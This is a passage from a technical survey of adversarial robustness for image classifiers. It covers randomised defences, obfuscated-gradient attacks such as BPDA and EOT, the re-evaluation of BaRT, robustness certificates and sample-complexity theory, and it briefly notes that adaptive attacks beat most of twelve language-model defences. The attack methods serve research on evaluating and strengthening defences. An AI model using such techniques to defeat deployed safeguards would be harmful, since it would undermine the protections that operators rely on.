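Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over classifiers, and $Q$ ranges over the environments that the attacker can reach by moving each input at most $\epsilon$. The loss must be bounded and satisfy a mild continuity condition. The zero-one loss meets both requirements for networks with continuous activation functions if ties count as errors. At the equilibrium, an attacker who knows the exact mixture $\mu$ does no more damage than one who had to choose an attack before seeing it, so the defender needs to keep secret only which classifier is drawn each time.

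Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, showed that their version of the game has no equilibrium if both sides must play fixed strategies, and that a randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one. Some games don't require randomisation. If the loss and the set of models are both convex, Meunier and colleagues find no gap between the two orders of play, even for fixed classifiers. Bose and colleagues rely on similar conditions for their equilibrium. For a linear classifier and a max-norm attacker, they show that the best generator is deterministic, provided that none of the classifier's weights is zero. It shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, which pulls the averages of the two classes towards each other. Neural networks meet neither set of conditions, so a gap is possible for them.

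The practical benefit of randomising is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' randomised classifier reached 55% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, against 42% for adversarial training. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks by attacking the whole mixture, updating one network at a time, and occasionally adjusting the probability of using each network. Robust accuracy rose by a little more than one point, with no loss on unaltered pictures. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues kept the better of two runs for each set-up and acknowledge that precise conclusions are difficult. Attacks on random models are also hard to get right, so even these gains may be overestimated.

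### A secret gives a weaker guarantee

Randomising helps the defender only if the attacker has to respond to the probabilities and not to the current draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains why in a game about monitoring a network. If the attacker sees each draw before choosing, the defender's expected result is an average of the results of fixed configurations, and an average can't beat the best of them.

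Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the model tosses a new coin each time and the attacker needs only one success, the chance of succeeding within $k$ tries is $1-2^{-k}$, or 97% for five tries. A claim about a randomised model must therefore state how many tries the attacker gets. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that the same altered input can fool the model on one draw and fail on the next, so testers can't simply count the inputs that work.

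Sometimes a trainer can remove the secret. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that draws many random values in advance, runs the classifier with each, and takes a majority vote. The resulting classifier is fixed, and its loss under attack is closely related to that of the random one. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. The method needs a clear majority, so in the coin game it would just turn the mixture back into L or R.

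A bound for the fully informed attacker also covers every attacker who knows less, but a bound that assumes the attacker lacks some secret no longer holds once the secret is known. A defender relying on the second kind of bound would also have to show that nobody can work out the secret from the model's answers, and an attacker can come close to doing so by training a substitute model. A coin toss that the model uses once and discards is easier to protect than a bit string that stays the same for years, and either is easier to replace than a trained network.

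### Defences that only hid the gradient

Some defences depend on ignorance even though the attacker has all the weights. They make the gradient useless, so a standard attack fails while the harmful inputs remain where they were. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step that can't be differentiated, such as rounding.
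- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control on the way through a very long computation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine papers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without proving it. The attacker knew the network and the defence, but for any random choices knew only the distribution, not the values drawn. All the methods except the two kinds of adversarial training obscured the gradient. The table gives each method's accuracy under attack, with Euclidean radii scaled by image size.

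| Method | What it does | Pictures | Radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, max-norm | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, max-norm | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | ImageNet | 0.005, Euclidean | 0% |
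| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, max-norm | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position | ImageNet | 0.031, max-norm | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, max-norm | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the output of a generator | MNIST | 0.005, Euclidean | 55% |
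| Adversarial training with PGD | Trains on attacked pictures | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, max-norm | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attacks made on an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, max-norm | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven gradient-hiding methods as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Some attacks would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but the imperfect search it actually runs happens to disrupt them. The detector is a special case because its inventors had not proposed it as a defence. The new attacks did not refute the original claims for either kind of adversarial training.

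Thermometer encoding shows how a gradient shatters. With ten levels, the colour value 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. A small change usually leaves the code as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model as usual but, when computing the gradient, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one that behaves similarly. If a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the same picture, as JPEG compression does, the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing:

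$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla f\ \text{evaluated at}\ g(x).$$

Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50% alone and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The model with the encoding had trained against a comparatively weak attack and never learned to resist a stronger one.

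Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

Ten random draws per step were enough for EOT to defeat stochastic activation pruning. The paper that introduced random resizing reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

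When a defence involves a very long computation, the attacker can change variables. If the defence pushes every picture towards some set of outputs, the attacker searches directly within that set, because the defence leaves pictures there unchanged.

### The rise and re-evaluation of BaRT

If ten draws defeat a handful of random transformations, a defender might use far more of them. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines 25 transformations, including swirls, added noise, contrast changes and JPEG compression. Each was easy to defeat alone. The paper's defense, BaRT, applies up to ten of them in random order, both in training and in use. Choosing ten of 25 in order gives almost 12 trillion sequences, and each transformation also has random settings.

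NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports that, with ten transformations, an ImageNet classifier correctly classified 65% of unaltered pictures and 36% of attacked ones. The advertised 24-fold gain compares this 36% with 1.5% for an earlier adversarially trained network, which is a very weak baseline. Targeted attacks never succeeded. The tests used both BPDA and EOT, with up to 40 draws per step, and took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines. The paper also counts the computation an attacker needs in BaRT's favour, by analogy with cryptography. But the computation needed for one attack doesn't show how much another would need, because the next may be better designed.

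*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) gave evidence against BaRT, which Mucsányi and colleagues call one of the best defences available even in 2023. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT with advice from its inventors, who could not release the original code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a max-norm radius of 16/255. The table shows BaRT's accuracy for each way the attacker obtains the gradient.

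| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 88.1% |
| BPDA for most transformations, as in the original tests | 52.3% |
| Pretending that every transformation does nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% |

About half of BaRT's apparent robustness came from a poor approximation in the attack used to test it. For that attack, BaRT's inventors trained small networks to imitate the transformations. Each output pixel in these networks depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks can't imitate a crop, which may move part of a 224-pixel-wide picture much further. They were also trained on clean pictures, but during the attack their inputs had already been altered by other transformations. Even the crude attack that ignored the transformations worked better than the one that used these networks.

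Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this kind. They chose from 33 transformations, using only differentiable ones so that nothing would hide the gradient, and tuned the settings for robustness. Next, they improved the attack. Standard EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses, whereas the new attack averages the model's raw scores first, then maximises the lead of the best wrong class over the right one. This makes the gradient less noisy. The attack also gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and it combines several kinds of momentum, which carry over part of the direction from earlier steps.

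| Attack on the tuned defence | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Standard EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, a defence that seemed to keep 71% accuracy actually kept 6%, while PGD training kept 37% on the same pictures. On CIFAR-10, the tuned defence offered some protection, but less than PGD training, which kept 45%. The researchers also trained the tuned defence on attacked pictures, which brought it to 41% on CIFAR-10 but only 9% on Imagenette. They used 50 attack steps per picture during this training, but their attack needs more than 1,000 before it stops improving.

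These tests show that the attack used to support the original claims was too weak, although they don't measure the exact network behind those claims. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still lists BaRT among the few defences that have held up, citing 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a customised white-box attack. Ordinary adversarial training achieves higher accuracy without randomness.

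### How to test a claim of robustness

A test should start from a written statement of what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and which strategies are allowed. A good example from Athalye and colleagues is a claim of 90% accuracy within a max-norm radius of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. For a randomised model, the statement should also say whether the attacker sees the random draws and how many attempts count.

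The tester then runs several standard attacks and keeps the worst result for each input. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 30% of the inputs. The model's accuracy is 70% when measured with either attack alone. If the two sets of fooled inputs have no inputs in common, its worst-case accuracy is at most 40%.

AutoAttack works this way, and one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Its programme is fixed, so a tester can't shorten it or use spare computing time to make it stronger. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles for a chosen budget. They count each forward or backward pass as a query, so these are white-box queries, not calls to a remote service. Each attack searches for the smallest change that causes the model to make an error, which gives the accuracy at every radius. They assemble the ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack, or the extra running time, that brings the most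 improvement per query.

They chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows for how many of these 13 models the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, judged over the whole range of radii.

| Norm on the change | 4,000 queries per input | 12,000 queries per input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes ($p=1$) | 8 | 13 |
| Euclidean | 12 | 12 |
| Max-norm | 9 | 10 |

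The Euclidean result at 4,000 queries is the most useful, since AutoAttack used as many as 7,566. The choice of attack matters less under the max-norm, because AutoAttack and the largest ensemble both came within 2% of the best result the whole pool of attacks achieved. An attack outside the pool might do better. All the models were adversarially trained, so the results may not carry over to defences that use randomness or hide the gradient. AutoAttack measured 85% on the tuned random defence, where the true figure was 6% or less. It usually stops as soon as it has fooled the model once, and a random model may answer correctly on the next draw.

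The tester must design attacks for the particular defence, after every detail of it is final. This means using exact gradients wherever they exist, averaging over random draws, adding attack steps until accuracy stops falling, and trying robust substitute models as well as ordinary ones. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to a final measurement on test data. If the defender changes the defence afterwards, the old result no longer counts and the tester has to attack the new version. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attackers beat most of 12 language-model defences more than 90% of the time.

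Some results show that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list five, and warn that a defence may obscure its gradient without producing any of them:

1. A one-step attack does better than one with many steps, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
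3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
4. Random search, for example over 100,000 points in the norm ball, finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed.
5. A much larger radius doesn't raise the attack success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown the second sign. The white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while pictures altered to fool a different network lowered it to 67%. The original tests of BaRT could not have revealed this sign because they included no black-box attacks, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out.

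## What can be proved: certificates and finite samples

A low loss in adversarial training can be misleading in two ways. The attack may have missed the worst change to some inputs, and the training examples are only a sample of what the model will meet. If the attack finds the altered input $\hat x_i$ for example $i$, the expected loss under the worst attack splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\ell(f(\hat x_i),y_i)}_{\text{measured}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)-\ell(f(\hat x_i),y_i)\Big)}_{\text{attack gap}}+\text{sampling gap}.$$

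The sampling gap is the robust generalization gap from the first section. Even a perfect attack leaves this gap when the sample is small, and collecting more data does not correct for a weak attack.

### Bounding the attacker from above

PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound. If the correct class still scores highest under the upper bound, no attack within the strategy space can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The bound must be quick to compute, and it must be tight, because a loose bound fails to certify some safe inputs.

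The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a range for every number in the network instead of a single value. If the input ranges of a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, the output ranges of the linear step $Wx+b$ have midpoints $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then acts on both ends of each range.

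Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The right class's score exceeds the wrong class's by a margin of $h_1-h_2$. At the input $(0.5,\,0.3)$ the margin is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. The attacker may change each input by up to the radius.

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $x_1+x_2$ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
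| Range of $x_1-x_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Range of $h_2$ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Lowest lead according to the intervals | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| True lowest lead | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At radius 0.1, the interval bounds prove that the answer can't change. At radius 0.2 they no longer prove this, although it is still true. The bound of −0.2 combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which can't occur together because the first requires $x_1=0.3$ and the second requires $x_1=0.7$. Interval bounds certify this input up to a radius of 0.15, half of the true limit of 0.3.

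A more careful verifier can recover the rest by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1-x_2$ is positive, the lead simplifies to $2x_2$, which is at least 0.2 at radius 0.2. Otherwise $h_2$ is zero and the lead is $x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.4. The lead is positive in both cases, so the input is safe. This method, called branch-and-bound, settles every input given enough time, but $k$ undecided ReLUs can produce up to $2^k$ cases. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds that track how the units depend on the same inputs.

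A trainer can also make the network easier to verify by minimising the upper bound during training. This keeps the intervals narrow but usually lowers accuracy. A method called MTL-IBP reduces this drop by minimising a weighted sum of the loss under attack and the loss from interval bounds.

An early alternative came from Raghunathan and colleagues, for networks with one hidden layer. As Yin and colleagues restate it, the most that a max-norm attacker can add to a wrong class's lead over the right one is

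$$\frac{\epsilon}{4}\max_{P\succeq0,\;\mathrm{diag}(P)\le1}\langle Q,P\rangle,$$

where the matrix $Q$ depends only on the weights. Finding the exact maximum would mean searching over combinations of signs. The semidefinite bound replaces the products of those signs with a matrix $P$ that shares some of their properties, which makes the problem convex. One solution for each pair of classes serves every input, since $Q$ doesn't depend on the input.

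### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds look inside the network. Randomised smoothing needs only its answers, so it works for networks of any size or design. It turns a classifier $f$ into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose $f$ gives the top class with probability $p>1/2$ when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier's answer then can't change under any alteration whose Euclidean length is below

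$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28\approx0.64$.

The proof is based on the classifier, among all base classifiers with the same $p$, whose top-class probability falls fastest under attack. This classifier predicts the top class on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker pushes the input straight towards the other side. A push of length $s$ lowers the probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s/\sigma)$. In the example, a push of 0.3 can lower it from 90% to 75%, and a push of 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where the top class may lose its majority.

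Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if the model gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, we can only say with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at this noise level. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computation increases it by about half. Using more noise can enlarge the radius with less computation, but it makes the pictures harder to classify.

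The attacker may know the weights and the noise level, but the defender should draw fresh noise for each vote, because an attacker who knew the draws could tailor the perturbation to them. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to $f$ alone. A Euclidean radius also guarantees only a much smaller max-norm radius when the input has many dimensions. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers every max-norm change of up to $0.64/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 3/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74.

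Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved this radius in 2019, certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer. The true robust accuracy lies between two measurable numbers:

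$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

If the verifier runs out of time on an input, that input counts as uncertified, so a wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can come from a weak verifier, a weak attack or both.

Recent work on certified training has concentrated on fairly small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses seven-layer convolutional networks and reports accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under AutoAttack, and certified accuracy. The radii are 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

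In 2024, De Palma and colleagues set a common reference point with methods that include MTL-IBP. They certified about 64% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures at 2/255 and about 35% at 8/255, with networks that classified about 80% and 53% of unaltered pictures correctly. The leading RobustBench model at 8/255 scores 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures. The 40-point difference at 8/255 shows how much a trainer currently gives up to have a proof, but it doesn't measure how loose the certificates are, because the networks are different.

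*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a certified network to imitate one that resists attacks well, which requires extra computation in training or verification. At 2/255, it still compares its results with those of De Palma and colleagues. It leaves 8/255 out of that comparison because another family of methods does better there. Those methods build networks whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes (a Lipschitz bound), so the top class's lead over the others directly gives a certified radius.

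The computation needed for verification has become a limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of six networks trained with MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. It mixes moderately hard inputs with some that a leading verifier could not settle within a substantial time limit. The case made for the benchmark is that better certified training has little practical value if the guarantees take too much computation to establish. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), each verification experiment outside MNIST used 14 processor cores and one H100, a data-centre graphics chip.

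### How many more examples robustness needs

The sampling gap of one finished model is easy to measure on fresh data. We need theory to answer the harder questions of how much data to collect and whether minimising the training loss under attack is the right method.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, answer the first question for a problem simple enough to solve. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where the entries of $\theta$ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each number has standard deviation $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. A single training example is then enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. The trainer flips the example's sign if it came from the second class, then uses the result as the weight vector of a linear classifier.

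Under a max-norm attack the same classifier can fail completely. With $n$ examples, the trainer averages them into a weight vector $w$, which equals $\theta$ plus leftover noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. On a new input the margin is about $d$. The attacker subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the leftover noise contributes roughly $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$ to this. Without an attacker, the noise would mostly cancel out. To keep its contribution below a fixed fraction of $d$, the trainer needs

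$$n\;\gtrsim\;\epsilon^2\sigma^2\;\propto\;\epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for a robust error of 1%, for radii up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The attacker in this proof makes the same change to every input of a class and doesn't need to see the model. Moving from CIFAR-10's 3,072 numbers per picture to the 150,528 of a typical ImageNet input would multiply the number of examples required by 7.

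The shape of the data matters as much as its dimension. If every number is either −1 or 1, linear classifiers need still more examples, and the number needed grows almost in proportion to $d$. But a classifier that first rounds each number to −1 or 1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this explains the good results on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Adding a rounding step there greatly reduced the number of examples needed. When they added data on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. Real photographs don't follow Gaussian distributions, so the formula can't predict how many are needed, but the later gains from millions of synthetic pictures are consistent with its implication that more data helps accuracy under attack.

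### Bounds that hold for every model in a class

Training picks the model that looks best on the sample, so a bound fixed in advance has to cover every model that training might pick. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ih(z_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. A class that fits coin tosses well can also fit accidents of the sample. For losses between 0 and $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

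$$\text{risk under attack}\;\le\;\text{training loss under attack}+2B\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F})+3B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\tilde\ell_{\mathcal F}$ contains the models' worst-case losses. This closes the sampling gap only, because the training loss in the formula is the one under the true worst attack.

For linear classifiers whose weight vectors have $p$-norm at most $W$, Yin and colleagues find that a max-norm attacker adds at most

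$$\frac{\epsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

to the complexity of the classifiers' margins, and that this is the right order of magnitude. If $W$ limits the Euclidean length of the weights, quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the added term. If it limits the sum of their absolute values, the number of pixels drops out. In tests with 1,000 MNIST digits, a penalty on that sum did reduce the gap, and the gap grew with the dimension.

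For neural networks, the attacker's term is at least of order $r\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, where $r$ limits the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, which can be huge. For one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues also combine the semidefinite bound with a complexity bound. The error under attack on new data is then at most the share of training examples that lack a certified lead, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows, so the result closes both gaps. Nobody has an equally useful bound for the networks at the top of RobustBench.

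### When the best training loss is the wrong target

In ordinary classification, if a class of models has finite VC dimension, then with enough data, minimising the training error reliably gives a model close to the best in the class on new inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that this guarantee fails under attack. It constructs a class with VC dimension 1 that contains a perfectly robust model, yet no method that returns a model from the class can reliably find a robust one, however much data it has.

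The construction uses inputs whose right answer is always $+1$ and whose norm balls don't overlap. Each classifier is wrong only at a few isolated points, and no two classifiers are wrong at the same point. A trainer can choose a classifier that makes no mistakes near the training inputs, but learns nothing about where else it is wrong. For every sample size, some version of this class gives a trainer who chooses from it at least a 1/7 chance of a robust error above 1/8.

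A majority vote avoids this problem. Suppose three classifiers each misclassify a separate part of the same norm ball. An attacker can fool any one of them, but the other two still answer correctly, so the vote is correct. The vote isn't a member of the class, so learning theorists call the method "improper". Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper method works for every class with finite VC dimension, although their bound on the number of examples was exponential in that dimension.

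Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces this to a linear bound with a much simpler method. The trainer draws random subsamples of the data with replacement, minimises the training error under attack on each, and lets the resulting models vote. If a perfectly robust model exists in the class, the vote's robust error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of order

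$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The number of models has to grow with the dual VC dimension. For linear classifiers, this is about as large as the VC dimension, but in the worst case a VC dimension of 10 requires 2,047 training runs. Montasser proves that with fewer runs than the dual VC dimension, some problems have at least a one-in-three chance of a robust error above 1/5, no matter how many examples the trainer has. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

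The theorem assumes that each run finds the true minimum under the true worst attack, but PGD training doesn't guarantee either. The bound is also too large to be informative for a network with more weights than examples. Still, the theorem is a good reason to test a vote of several adversarially trained networks when a single one generalises badly.

### The radius as a confidence region

Distributionally robust optimisation is another way to close the sampling gap. If a ball around the training distribution contains the true distribution with 95% probability, then with the same probability every model's true risk is at most its worst-case risk over the ball. The trainer doesn't need to measure the complexity of the model class.

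For Wasserstein balls this takes a very large radius. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives the standard rate. When the dimension $d$ is more than twice the exponent $p$ of the distance, the radius can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving the radius therefore takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or 1,024 times in ten dimensions. For images made up of 3,072 numbers, the radius with a million examples is less than half a per cent smaller than with one.

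The slow rate comes from requiring the ball to contain the true distribution, which isn't necessary. It is enough for the worst-case risk to exceed the true risk for the models in question. For example, a Pearson ball around the training examples never contains a continuous distribution. Yet its worst-case loss is the average plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation, and at $\rho=1.645^2/n$ this is the usual 95% upper confidence limit for the mean loss of one fixed model. With 10,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 0.008 above the average. In linear regression with absolute error, the worst case adds $\epsilon\|\beta\|_*$ to the average loss. If the sampling error is at most $K\|\beta\|_*/\sqrt n$ for every $\beta$, a radius of $\epsilon=K/\sqrt n$ is enough in any dimension.

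When the radius describes a real attacker, it shouldn't shrink at all. The relevant comparison is then between the worst case around the sample and the worst case around the true distribution, at the same radius. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove that a model trained on the sample satisfies

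$$\sup_{C(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell_{\hat\theta}]\;\le\;\inf_\theta\sup_{C(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell_\theta]+4D_n+\text{optimisation error}+t$$

with probability at least $1-\exp(-t^2n/2\beta^2)$, less the probability that the optimiser fails. Here $C$ is the transport cost, $\beta$ is the highest possible loss, and $D_n$ is $12/\sqrt n$ times an integral that measures the complexity of the model class.

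With 50,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1, chance variation in the sample adds at most 0.011 to the bound at 95% confidence. The complexity term, $4D_n$, is much larger. It would be 0.21 even if the integral were only 1. The result also requires the loss to change at a limited rate as the input changes, which excludes zero-one loss. Within these limits, it covers the hard radius of PGD training and many of the soft-edged cost functions that work slightly better in practice. Its error terms don't grow as the radius shrinks, unlike those of one earlier bound. For classification, Birrell and Shen extend the result to attackers who both move examples and reweight them.

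### Concave certificates

Chu contributes a bound on the attack gap for Wasserstein balls. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the most that the loss on any training example can rise when the example moves by at most $t$. The height at $\epsilon$ of the lowest concave curve that never falls below $\Delta$ is an upper bound on how much an attacker with an average budget of $\epsilon$ can add to the training loss. A similar construction for each example separately gives a matching lower bound.

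The four points used earlier to illustrate the average limit, at distances 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5 from a decision boundary, make a good test. With zero-one loss, $\Delta$ jumps from 0 to 1 at distance 0.5, so the concave curve rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there.

| Average budget | Lower bound | True worst-case error | Concave certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 67% | 100% |

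The certificate is exact at the small budget, but it is useless at the larger one because it assumes every point is as close to the boundary as the nearest point. A Lipschitz bound would fail at both budgets because the loss jumps and so has no finite rate of change. A gradient estimate would be zero.

For deep networks, Chu replaces the exact curve with one that can be computed layer by layer. The resulting bound can be tighter than the Lipschitz bound for layers whose output levels off. For example, a sigmoid's output can never change by more than 1, but its Lipschitz bound for an input change of 10 is 2.5. For linear and ReLU layers, the new bound is no better than the Lipschitz bound. Chu stresses that the new bound doesn't depend explicitly on width or depth, but it still multiplies the layers' norms, so twenty layers with norm 2 give a factor of about a million.

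Chu also uses the certificate to bound the sampling gap. For a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion examples, a standard Rademacher bound contains a term of about 365, which is far too large to be useful. The concave bound avoids that term but needs a radius large enough to include the true distribution. In GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions, a billion examples shrink this radius by only about 0.2%. The certificate is therefore more convincing when the trainer chooses the radius to represent an attacker.

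### Error bars for the best possible risk

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, ask how much the lowest achievable risk under attack varies from one sample to another. They allow every possible classifier, including ones that answer with probabilities, and charge the attacker for distance. Their first central limit theorem is

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\mathcal R(\mu^n)-\mathbb E\,\mathcal R(\mu^n)\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,s^2),$$

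where $\mathcal R(\mu^n)$ is the lowest risk on a sample of $n$ examples. It describes the scatter around the average sample result, which may itself differ from the true value. A second theorem is centred on the true value, but only after adding noise to the data. Both need a unique solution to a related transport problem. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes under conditions on the data, such as continuous distributions with connected supports.

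The theorems exclude the hard radius of ordinary adversarial training because the lowest possible error can jump when the data shift slightly. For example, suppose three equally likely classes are at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the attacker can move each by up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates. All three can reach the origin, where no classifier can do better than guess, so the lowest possible error is 2/3. If the third point is shifted left by any amount, it can no longer meet the others, and the lowest error drops to 1/3. No smooth approximation can reproduce this jump. Kim and Kwon use cost functions such as $(\text{distance}/\epsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, which approach the hard radius as $p$ grows.

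They also bound the excess risk of the classifier learned from a sample. In three or more dimensions, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, because nothing restricts the classifier. If the data have bounded range and lie close to a surface of lower dimension, a number just above that dimension can replace $d$. Birrell and Shen's faster rate depends on a restricted model class, so the two results don't conflict.

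### A complete guarantee

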